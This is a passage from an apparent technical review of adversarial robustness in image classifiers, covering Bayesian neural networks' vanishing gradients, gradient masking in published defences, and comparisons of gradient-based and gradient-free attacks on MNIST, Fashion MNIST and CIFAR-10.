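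Their attack followed gradients. They maximised a related quantity for the first 300 steps to keep the gradients from rounding to zero where the model was very confident.

### Gradients at right angles to the data

Most settings of 784 pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction are digits. The data manifold is the set of inputs that can actually occur, pictured as a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. In a small example from Bortolussi and colleagues, an input has two coordinates, but all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which is the manifold. The data never vary at right angles to this line, so they provide no information about how the output should change in that direction.

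*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* starts with a network that has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss stays at zero along the manifold, so any nonzero loss gradient must be perpendicular to it. Perpendicular directions exist only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, so the network can be vulnerable to gradient-based attacks only there.

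The next step is that for every such network there is another one with the same outputs on the data and the opposite gradient off them. On the line, take a function $h$ of the midpoint $s = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and two networks that compute

$$f_+(x) = h(s) + 3(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_-(x) = h(s) - 3(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both equal $h(s)$ wherever $x_1 = x_2$, so no amount of data from the line can distinguish them. If an attacker moves the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 0.9)$, the output of $f_+$ rises by 0.6 and that of $f_-$ falls by 0.6, so their average doesn't change. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network can represent both members of such a pair, for any smooth manifold and any gradient at right angles to it.

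A BNN averages over all the networks that fit the data, so the opposite gradients should cancel. For this to happen, networks with a given gradient need to have the same total probability as networks with the opposite one. It isn't enough for each network to have a partner, because a hundred networks with a gradient of $+1$ could share one partner with a gradient of $-1$, and their average would be close to $+1$. Carbone and colleagues argued that an uninformative prior makes these totals equal, since all networks that agree on the data then get the same posterior weight. Bortolussi and colleagues, who are the same six researchers, later described that step as a conjecture and set out to prove it.

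Stating the argument in terms of the loss also creates a problem. Squared error and cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so wherever they equal zero they are at their minimum, and their gradient is zero in every direction, including at right angles to the data. A loss of exactly zero would therefore protect an ordinary network from FGSM too. The argument makes more sense for the gradient of the network's output, which can be large at the same point and which an attacker can follow by targeting the logits instead of the loss. The later theorem is about this gradient.

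### The theorem for infinitely wide networks

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel $K(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. A BNN with independent normal priors on its weights turns into a GP as its layers become infinitely wide, and this makes an exact calculation possible. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with targets $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average function under the posterior is

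$$m(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j K(x, x_j), \qquad a = \big(K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the table of covariances between all pairs of training inputs. The numbers $a_j$ don't depend on $x$. The prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its covariances with the training inputs.

Theorem 1 of Bortolussi and colleagues assumes the following:

- The model is a GP with mean zero before training.
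- The kernel is a smooth function either of the distance between two inputs or of their dot product.
- The data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is a linear subspace, meaning a flat line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin.
- The average runs over the exact posterior.

Under these assumptions, for every $x$ in $\mathcal{M}$ and every direction $v$ at right angles to $\mathcal{M}$, the expected gradient of the GP's output $z$ in that direction is zero:

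$$\big\langle v \cdot \nabla_x z(x) \big\rangle = 0$$

To prove it, differentiate $m(x)$ in the direction $v$. Only the kernel depends on $x$, so it is enough to show that each $K(x, x_j)$ has a slope of zero in that direction. For the two types of kernel, the chain rule gives

$$v \cdot \nabla_x\, g(x \cdot x_j) = g'(x \cdot x_j)\,(v \cdot x_j)$$

$$v \cdot \nabla_x\, g(\|x - x_j\|^2) = 2\,g'(\|x - x_j\|^2)\; v \cdot (x - x_j)$$

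Both $x$ and $x_j$ lie in the subspace, and so does their difference. All three are at right angles to $v$, which makes both dot products zero. Every term of the sum vanishes, whatever the values of $a_j$ and however many training points there are. (The published statement also allows powers of the coordinate differences other than the square. With those the last step can fail, for example for data on the line $x_2 = 2x_1$.)

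The kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected BNN depends on the lengths of $x$ and $x'$ and on their dot product. The dependence on the length of $x$ adds a multiple of $v \cdot x$ to the kernel's slope in the direction $v$, and this term is also zero. In binary classification, the average score has the same form with different $a_j$, so the same proof applies.

The theorem concerns only the average gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the gradient's variance generally doesn't vanish, so each sampled network can still have a steep gradient off the data, as $f_+$ and $f_-$ do.

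A simpler argument, which isn't in either paper, shows where the cancellation comes from. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are blank in every training digit. Each such pixel's weights are always multiplied by zero, so the training data carry no information about them, and their posterior is the same as their prior, a normal distribution centred on zero. For every network in which brightening the pixel raises the score for "3", flipping the signs of those weights gives an equally probable network in which brightening it lowers the score at the same rate, so the average slope is exactly zero. If the prior on the first layer's weights treats all directions alike, the same holds for any direction at right angles to a linear subspace containing the training data. The argument doesn't require infinite width, but it does require an exact posterior and data that lie in a linear subspace.

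The assumption that the data lie in a flat subspace is the hardest to meet. The 60,000 MNIST training digits span almost all of the 784-dimensional space, apart from directions such as the blank edge pixels, so the theorem, applied strictly, doesn't cover the pixels where the digits are. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a curved surface is nearly flat over a short distance. This is plausible but not proved, and $\epsilon = 0.1$ on every pixel isn't obviously a short distance.

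### Leaving the subspace

A slope of zero at the image doesn't rule out a change of label 0.1 away, which is where gradient-free attacks search. Neither paper extends the theorem to such distances, but for one common kernel the formula for $m(x)$ does so in two lines. This is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar outputs. Start at a point $u$ in the subspace and move a distance $t$ along a unit vector $v$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to every training point grows by the same amount, $t^2$. So

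$$m(u + tv) = \sum_{j} a_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u - x_j\|^2 + t^2}{2\ell^2}\right) = e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\, m(u)$$

The average score shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from the data, but it never changes sign. Suppose the model has learned to output $+1$ for a 3 and $-1$ for an 8, and assigns labels by the sign of the average. Changing each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.1 moves the image by at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A score of 0.9 then falls no lower than 0.55 with $\ell = 2.8$, and no lower than 0.018 with $\ell = 1$. The model still labels the image a 3 in both cases.

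This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation. ZOO, Square Attack, HopSkipJump and a substitute model would fail for the same reason as PGD if they moved the image only off the subspace. A perturbation that also moves the image along the subspace, from $u$ to $u + \delta$, gives a score of $e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\, m(u + \delta)$. This has the same sign as $m(u + \delta)$, so an attack can succeed only if the model already mislabels $u + \delta$, a point in the subspace. In this ideal case, Bayesian averaging removes the weakness to perturbations off the data subspace.

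The result needs more than Theorem 1 does:

- **The kernel.** The squared-exponential kernel shrinks every term of the sum by the same factor. According to Gal and Smith, an infinitely wide layer of sine units has this kernel. With the kernel of the more usual ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the terms change by different factors and the sum could change sign. (With a kernel that depends only on the dot product, the average doesn't change at all off the subspace.)
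- **A neutral default.** The score shrinks towards the prior mean. If that were $-0.1$ instead of 0, a 3 would become an 8 far enough from the data.
- **A flat subspace.** On a curved manifold the distances to the training points no longer grow by the same amount. A point that moves straight outwards from the inner of two concentric spheres reaches the outer one, where the label should change.
- **Regression.** A classifier that averages probabilities has an average score of the same form, but its label doesn't depend on that score alone.
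- **The exact average.** With $\ell = 1$, a score of 0.018 is tiny compared with the spread between sampled functions, which is close to 1 that far from the data. An average over 100 samples has an error of about 0.1, so the label depends on which samples the model happened to draw.

An attacker who knows the 100 samples can look for a perturbation that pushes their average toward the wrong label, but drawing new samples would often reverse the effect. Bekasov and Murray saw the probability of the wrong label fall from 0.558 to 0.205 on a second set of samples.

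### Measured gradients

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on data from the line $x_1 = x_2$, where they could separate the two components of the gradient exactly. They trained one-hidden-layer networks, using HMC for the BNNs and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for single networks, and measured the output's gradient at 70 points on the line. With 512 neurons and an assumed noise level of $\sigma = 0.4$, the average gradient at right angles to the line was 0.0132 for the BNN and 0.1234 for the SGD network. Along the line, where the output has to change to fit the data, the gradients were 1.20 and 1.53.

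The advantage was smaller at lower noise levels. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the BNN's average gradient at right angles was 0.0479, still well under half the SGD figure. Bortolussi and colleagues say that the gradients shrink as networks get wider, as their theorem predicts. The average was lower with 512 neurons than with 16, but at $\sigma = 0.4$ it rose slightly in between, from 0.0556 with 16 neurons to 0.0613 with 64. If the prior treated both coordinates alike, the argument about blank pixels implies that the exact posterior average would be zero at every width. The measured gradients would then mostly be error from HMC and from averaging a limited number of samples.

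Nobody can separate the components this way on images, so both papers tracked the whole loss gradient as they averaged over more posterior samples. Carbone and colleagues reported that the gradient's components settled around zero by 100 samples on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format. The gradients fell faster and further with HMC than with VI. Individual sampled networks had much larger gradients, so confident predictions alone don't explain the decline.

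Some decline would occur with any model, though, because averaging 100 vectors that point in unrelated directions gives a vector about a tenth as long. Under the theorem, the average should keep falling towards zero. In a BNN with a usable gradient, it would level off at a small but consistent value, which would be enough for FGSM because the attack uses only the gradient's signs. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart in a plot. The HMC samples also may not represent the exact posterior well, since the network had about 1.8 million parameters and 60,000 training images, and Gal and Smith note that HMC doesn't scale well to large amounts of data.

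### Gradient-based attacks on trained networks

Bortolussi and colleagues then attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, at $\epsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion MNIST. They computed each gradient from 50 posterior samples. They used FGSM, 15 rounds of PGD, and CW, a gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the share of test images on which each attack failed.

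| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion MNIST, SGD | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

As the theory predicts, the attacks achieve less the closer the method gets to the exact posterior. On MNIST, PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy by 5 percentage points and the SGD network's by 65. On clean images, the HMC network was 7 points less accurate than the SGD network. On Fashion MNIST, PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy by 19 points at half the perturbation radius. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute this to the harder task, on which the BNN is further from the zero loss that the argument assumes.

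They also note that PGD and CW did little better than FGSM against the BNNs. This is right for HMC, where the differences were about 2 points or less, which is consistent with a gradient that carries no information. For VI on MNIST, PGD broke another 11.5% of the images, which suggests that the VI network's gradient was still useful to the attack.

These figures are much lower than those the same researchers published two years earlier. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues reported that the VI network on MNIST kept 93.8% accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$, compared with 50.8% in the later table. On Fashion MNIST, the VI network kept 91.6%, compared with 58.1% later at half the perturbation radius. The training settings differed, and the earlier tests used 500 images and 250 posterior samples per gradient. The later paper doesn't discuss the gap, which is larger than most of the differences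 between VI and SGD in its table.

The 2020 tests included a control attack that moves every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. On MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy was 85.0% under random signs, 96.0% under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD. Random signs also did more damage than either gradient-based attack in both Fashion MNIST tests, and did less only against VI on MNIST. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. The results are weaker evidence that the networks were robust, because the random attack found adversarial examples that PGD missed. A gradient-based attack that does worse than random signs may also be faulty, and Feng and colleagues later found errors in the attack code.

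Both papers also compare more than 1,000 networks with different widths, depths and training settings, measuring robustness by the largest change that FGSM caused in any class probability, averaged over the test images. Among networks trained with SGD, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones tended to be more robust, and wider networks were also more robust, as the theory predicts. VI networks showed a weaker version of the SGD trend, perhaps because VI understates the posterior's spread. The comparison relies on a one-step attack. The researchers also set a different $\epsilon$ for each training method according to its average robustness, so the plots can show how accuracy and robustness vary together within a method, but not how much more robust one method is than another.

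### The limit of the guarantee

Carbone and colleagues concede that no BNN reaches their theorem's limit in practice, and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given BNN comes. Bortolussi and colleagues later removed the need for infinite data, but their proof still requires infinite width and the exact posterior.

The 2025 journal version repeats the caution that the guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. Bortolussi and colleagues find their own test with ZOO somewhat encouraging, but suggest only that vanishing gradients may increase robustness to specific gradient-free attacks.

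## The case that a flat gradient only hides the weakness

The theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues covers only the slope of the averaged output at the image itself, but robustness depends on every image within $\epsilon$ of it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) coined the term "gradient masking" for defences that only remove the slope. They argued that such a defence leaves the adversarial examples in place and that an attacker can still find them by other means.

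### A slope and a distance

The margin $M$ stays positive as long as the label is correct, so the model is robust at $x$ if

$$\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} M(x+\eta) > 0$$

The gradient at $x$ gives a linear approximation of the margin, $M(x+\eta) \approx M(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x M(x)$. This approximation holds over a shorter distance when the margin curves more sharply. Proving robustness from a zero gradient also requires a bound on the curvature over the whole range of perturbations.

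Papernot and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly label adversarial images generated against it during training. They trained one MNIST network on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it at 0.3. FGSM fooled the network on 10.12% of images when it used the network's own gradient and on 38.54% when it used a substitute model's gradient, although the attacker knew less in the second case. The same attacks at 0.3 fooled a second network, trained at that radius, on only 0.91% and 1.31% of images. They concluded that training against small perturbations flattens the gradient near each image, whereas training against larger ones removes adversarial examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the first network, which was trained at half the radius used in the test.

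*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as its loss under the worst possible perturbation minus its loss under the perturbation that the attack finds. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If a model keeps 75% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, its obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points.

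### A gradient that rounds to zero

Suppose a classifier labels a digit correctly with a margin of 120, measured in logits. The attacker moves every pixel by $\delta$ in whichever direction hurts, and the margin falls in a straight line:

$$M(\delta) = 120 - 600\delta$$

The label flips at $\delta = 0.2$, well within a radius of $\epsilon = 0.3$. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-M})$, and its slope at the image is

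$$\frac{dL}{d\delta} = \frac{600}{1 + e^{120}} \approx 600\,e^{-120} \approx 5 \times 10^{-50}$$

Neural networks usually use 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. The true gradient is smaller than this, so it rounds to exactly 0, and neither FGSM nor PGD moves the image.

A random starting point barely helps PGD here. If the 784 pixels matter equally, random shifts of up to 0.3 mostly cancel out, typically changing the margin by about 4. At a margin of 116, the gradient still rounds to 0.

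Short probes also fail if the model returns only probabilities. At $\delta = \pm 0.0001$ the margins are 119.94 and 120.06, and the probability of the correct label rounds to 1 at both. The runner-up's probability rounds to 0, so taking logarithms, as ZOO does, doesn't recover the difference. At $\delta = 0.3$, however, the margin is $-60$, so a single query returns the wrong label.

That query assumes that the attacker already knows which way to push each pixel. Square Attack has to find this out by trial and error, and with rounded probabilities its trials all tie until the margin has fallen to about 17. Using logits removes the difficulty for all the attacks. The two short probes then differ by 0.12 over a distance of 0.0002, which gives the correct slope of $-600$, and backpropagation from the logits gives the same slope.

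A tiny but nonzero gradient wouldn't stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs. With a margin of $30 - 150\delta$, which also crosses zero at $\delta = 0.2$, the loss gradient is about $10^{-11}$, yet FGSM brings the margin to $-15$.

### Two slopes that cancel

Averaging can flatten a gradient without any rounding. Take two networks whose margins change with a perturbation $t$ as follows:

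$$M_1(t) = 1 + 10t - 100t^2, \qquad M_2(t) = 1 - 10t - 100t^2$$

At $t = 0$ their slopes are $+10$ and $-10$. The average of the two is

$$\bar M(t) = 1 - 100t^2$$

which is flat at $t = 0$ and negative beyond $t = \pm 0.1$. Averaging does bring some real robustness. Each network alone fails at a distance of 0.062 in its weaker direction, and the pair holds out to 0.1. But an evaluator who looked only at the gradient would expect the pair to hold out forever.

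PGD doesn't move if it starts exactly at the image, where the gradient is zero. ZOO, NES and SPSA also get no signal there, because they compare paired probes on opposite sides of the image and $\bar M(t) = \bar M(-t)$ at every distance. A small random start fixes this for all four attacks. Starting from $t = 0.02$, where the slope is $-4$, five steps of 0.02 take the attacker to $t = 0.12$, where the margin is $-0.44$. Square Attack doesn't need the random start, because it compares a distant point with the best point so far rather than with its mirror image.

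Near the image, this flat average, $1 - 100t^2$, looks like the safe one from the last section. That average, for an ideal BNN with a squared-exponential kernel, fell off as $e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}$ and never changed sign. With $\ell$ at about 0.07, it is approximately $e^{-100t^2}$, which has the same height, slope and curvature at $t = 0$ as $1 - 100t^2$. But at $t = 0.3$, $e^{-100t^2}$ is about 0.0001, still on the correct side of zero, while $1 - 100t^2$ is $-8$. Even exact measurements of height, slope and curvature at the image can't distinguish the two, so settling the dispute about BNNs requires testing points farther away.

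### Which attacks each kind of masking stops

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients by cause: operations without a usable derivative, randomness at prediction time, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Sorting by the shape of the loss around the image is more useful for choosing an attack. The last column assumes that adversarial examples exist within $\epsilon$ and that the attacker can make enough queries.

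| Masking | Typical cause | Attacks it stops | Attacks it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero over a wide area | Very large logits and rounding | FGSM and PGD on the loss, mostly even from random starts; ZOO, NES and often Square Attack on rounded probabilities | PGD or Square Attack on logits; HopSkipJump; transfer attacks |
| Cancelled at the image | Opposite slopes in an average | FGSM, PGD, ZOO, NES and SPSA started exactly at the image | PGD from a random start; Square Attack; HopSkipJump; transfer attacks |
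| Jagged | Outputs that jump at many small thresholds | FGSM and PGD; ZOO and NES with short probes | PGD on gradients averaged over a wide neighbourhood; SPSA with long probes; Square Attack |
| Random | A new draw of the model or the input at each query | FGSM and PGD with one draw per step; ZOO without repeated queries | PGD on gradients averaged over many draws; Square Attack with repeated queries |

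A BNN can combine three obstacles to an attack. The gradients of its sampled networks may cancel, it may draw new networks for each query, and it may be so confident that its predicted probabilities round to 1. An attack that overcomes one of these obstacles can still fail because of another.

### Distillation and other saturated models

Defensive distillation is a real case of the rounding example. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and then trained a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. They removed the division when they used the second network. It had learned logits large enough to compensate for the division, so without it they were very large. Attack success fell from 95% to under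 0.5%, and the gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$. Adding 69 to the margin in the formula above shrinks the gradient by the same factor.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced a label of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attacks, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, succeeded on every image, with or without distillation.

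Attacks that did not use the target's gradient also succeeded. Papernot and colleagues tried three temperatures, and at each one FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled network but succeeded when run on an undistilled substitute and transferred. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced Boundary Attack, reports that this attack also broke distillation, using only the network's output labels. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), two of distillation's inventors agreed that the method destroys the gradients that attacks need instead of reducing the model's error.

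Saturation can also be unintentional. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained with an unusual loss. Its largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near $-200$. PGD left it with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dividing all the logits by a constant lowered this to 18% without changing any of the network's predictions, suggesting that the first attack had overstated its robustness. The network classifies an image by finding which of ten fixed target vectors is nearest to the image's internal features. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked those distances directly, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

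In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks trained on voting data gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and their gradients were exactly zero during attacks. The researchers traced this to floating-point arithmetic and worked around it with a modified loss.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Individual cases like these may not be representative, so Athalye and colleagues examined every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table lists the cases for which the original paper reported a directly comparable figure.

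| Defence | What it does | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | Deletes and restores pixels, or rebuilds the image from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Rescales and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
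| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that are more probable under a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The seventh defence, Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator, kept 55% on MNIST.

Athalye and colleagues got these results by repairing the gradient, not by using gradient-free attacks. When a step had no usable derivative, they ran the model normally and replaced the step with a smooth approximation only while backpropagating. For example, a thermometer code rises in steps as a pixel gets brighter, so they differentiated a smooth ramp instead. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random patterns as computationally impossible, but that attack reduced their defence's accuracy to zero.

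Averaging the gradient over draws, the repair for attacks on random defences, doesn't carry over neatly to BNNs. The average estimates the expected gradient, which vanishes under the theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues. If their theorem applied to a trained BNN, the repair would bring the attacker's estimate closer to zero.

Stochastic activation pruning is the defence in the list that most resembles a BNN. It switches off random units at prediction time, much like Monte Carlo dropout. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step on a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at 0.031. If the gradients had cancelled, averaging would have weakened the attack, so they evidently shared a direction. But the pruned networks are again variants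 of one network, so the result doesn't transfer to samples from an exact posterior.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, one of which is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. This sign was already present in the original tests of thermometer encoding, where images made on another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. The absence of such signs proves less than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking don't fit them.

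### SPSA against blocked gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, and they did use a gradient-free attack. They chose SPSA because it compares the loss at points a finite distance apart.

Their clearest example is JPEG compression. The defended model compresses each image before classifying it, and the rounding inside JPEG has no useful derivative. Earlier tests therefore attacked the classifier alone and then compressed the resulting images. Under this attack, the defended model kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2 grey levels out of 255. When SPSA queried the compressor and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

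SPSA lowered PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10% at a radius of 8 grey levels. The attack requires so much computation that this test used only 100 images, but Athalye and colleagues had already lowered the same defence's accuracy to 9% using a repaired gradient. The close agreement between two unrelated methods is good evidence that the adversarial examples existed all along.

Uesato and colleagues broke two other defences in the study without a gradient-free attack. One was a denoising network that had won a 2017 competition on adversarial defences. Its accuracy was 75% on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, but fell to 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser as well. Nobody had used the denoiser's gradient before, although it was never masked. The other defence was random resizing, whose accuracy fell from 36% to 1% when they averaged the gradient over random resizings.

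### A defence built to mask

Nearly all of these designers masked gradients by accident, but the designers of k-winners-take-all did it on purpose. In each layer, their network keeps the largest activations (the top 10% in the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are kept, and the output jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found flat stretches broken by jumps, so the gradient at any point is accurate only within its own stretch. The largest change in the plot was only 0.1%, however.

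The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$, and 50.0% with adversarial training. They also claimed an advantage under black-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that, if the claim were true, this would be the first defence in which gradient masking protected against both kinds of attack, but that the designers had tried only a weak transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so surviving one is weak evidence for 50% accuracy.

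They suspected that a black-box attack with long probes would work. The attack they finally ran still used gradients, but at each step it averaged them over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, with noise as large as $\epsilon$. It ran for 100 steps, which required two million gradients per image. Accuracy fell to 0%, and to 0.16% for the version with adversarial training.

So k-winners-take-all cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, which on its own left about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this radius in tests by Athalye and colleagues. The training attack couldn't find the real adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Thermometer encoding had similarly weakened adversarial training, leaving 30% accuracy.

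Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, including several ensembles. They chose the thirteen before attacking them and reported every result, so the list isn't a selection of successes. Their results are a strong reason to distrust a model when the only evidence of its robustness is that it withstood PGD. However, none of the thirteen was a BNN with samples close to the exact posterior.

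### Models on which Square Attack beat PGD

The clearest evidence that a gradient-free attack can outdo PGD on the same model comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Two of the defences they tested come from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) had already reported that both defences distort the loss surface without making the network robust, and that PGD breaks them with enough random restarts.

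The table shows robust accuracy under PGD and under a single run of Square Attack. In the last row, the radius of 2.5 limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The network in that row was trained only against perturbations with a per-pixel limit.

| Model | Radius | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 0.3 per pixel | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 restarts) | 6.1% |
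| MNIST, logit squeezing | 0.3 per pixel | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000) | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 0.063 per pixel | 27.0% | 1.7% (100) | 7.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.5 in total | 69.2% | 36.0% (100) | 2.4% |

In the first three rows, the gradient still led to adversarial examples from a few starting points, and Square Attack mostly saved the attacker a very large number of restarts. The last row is more serious, because even 100 restarts left PGD more than 30 points short.

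Other gradient-free attacks did much worse on that last model. Its accuracy was 32.4% under Bandits, 75.8% under SimBA (another random search) and 94.9% under SignHunter. SignHunter tries only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, which makes poor use of a Euclidean limit. An evaluator who ran PGD once and then used SignHunter as the gradient-free check would have found SignHunter weaker than PGD, seen no sign of masking, and credited the network with 69% accuracy under attack when the true figure was at most 2.4%.

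### Where PGD does better

Gradient-based attacks are usually stronger than gradient-free ones on adversarially trained models. Uesato and colleagues included one such model as a control, since they had no reason to suspect masking. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8 grey levels, it kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so the model's robustness to the gradient-based attack carried over almost completely to the gradient-free one. Athalye and colleagues also found no obfuscation in adversarial training and failed to reduce the accuracy its designers had claimed.

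This is plausibly because the trainer runs PGD over the full radius and corrects the network wherever PGD succeeds, so the network learns robustness to finite perturbations from the start. Training could still make PGD fail by masking the gradient rather than by making the network robust. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one-step attacks produced masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports masking under some settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training.

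MNIST is a partial exception. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 88.13% accuracy under the best white-box attack known in 2019 and 88.25% under Square Attack. A TRADES network kept 93.33% under the best white-box attack and 92.58% under Square Attack. Both gaps, measured at a per-pixel radius of 0.3, are under one percentage point, compared with more than 30 on the adversarially trained network in the table.

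A gradient-free attack that does worse than PGD may also just be weak. Uesato and colleagues measured the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 at 2% under SPSA and 43% under ZOO, using the same batch of 2,048 for each gradient estimate. Because the network had no defence, the 43% reflects only ZOO's inefficiency.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on a range of kernel classifiers and finds SPSA weaker on all but one type, which the paper takes as confirmation that the others don't mask gradients. One of the others is kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel. Its prediction has the same formula as $m(x)$, the posterior average of a Gaussian process, so this comes close to a test of the idealised BNN in the last section. PGD's advantage suggests that the formula has a useful gradient on clothing images and handwritten characters, but it is much weaker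 evidence that there is no hidden weakness. SPSA used 16 or 32 samples per estimate, against a batch size of 8,192 in the main tests of Uesato and colleagues, and its probes were at most 0.001 long. Probes that short would have missed the failure at 0.1 on $1 - 100t^2$.

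## The case that the two kinds of robustness are separate

The masked models of the last section withstood PGD but fell to gradient-free attacks. Conversely, several defences make a classifier hard to attack using only its outputs, while leaving PGD an accurate gradient to follow. If either kind of robustness can exist without the other, a BNN's robustness to PGD doesn't establish whether it would survive Square Attack, which has to be tested separately.

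Few researchers argue outright that the two kinds of robustness are separate. Work on protecting online classifiers mostly assumes it, because the attacker there can send images to a model but can't download its weights. The two can differ only in a model that has adversarial examples within $\epsilon$, since a model without any resists both kinds of attack.

### Noise on the input

The simplest of these defences adds a little random noise to every image before classifying it. In the version that Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse, a query for $x$ returns the scores at $x + \nu v$, where $v$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\nu$ sets its size. An attacker who measures the slope of the margin $M$ with a probe of length $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ then computes

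$$\hat g = \frac{M(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - M(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u$$

Suppose the margin is close to a straight line around the image, with gradient $g$. The numerator splits into two parts:

$$\mu\, g\cdot u \;+\; \nu\, g\cdot (v_1 - v_2)$$

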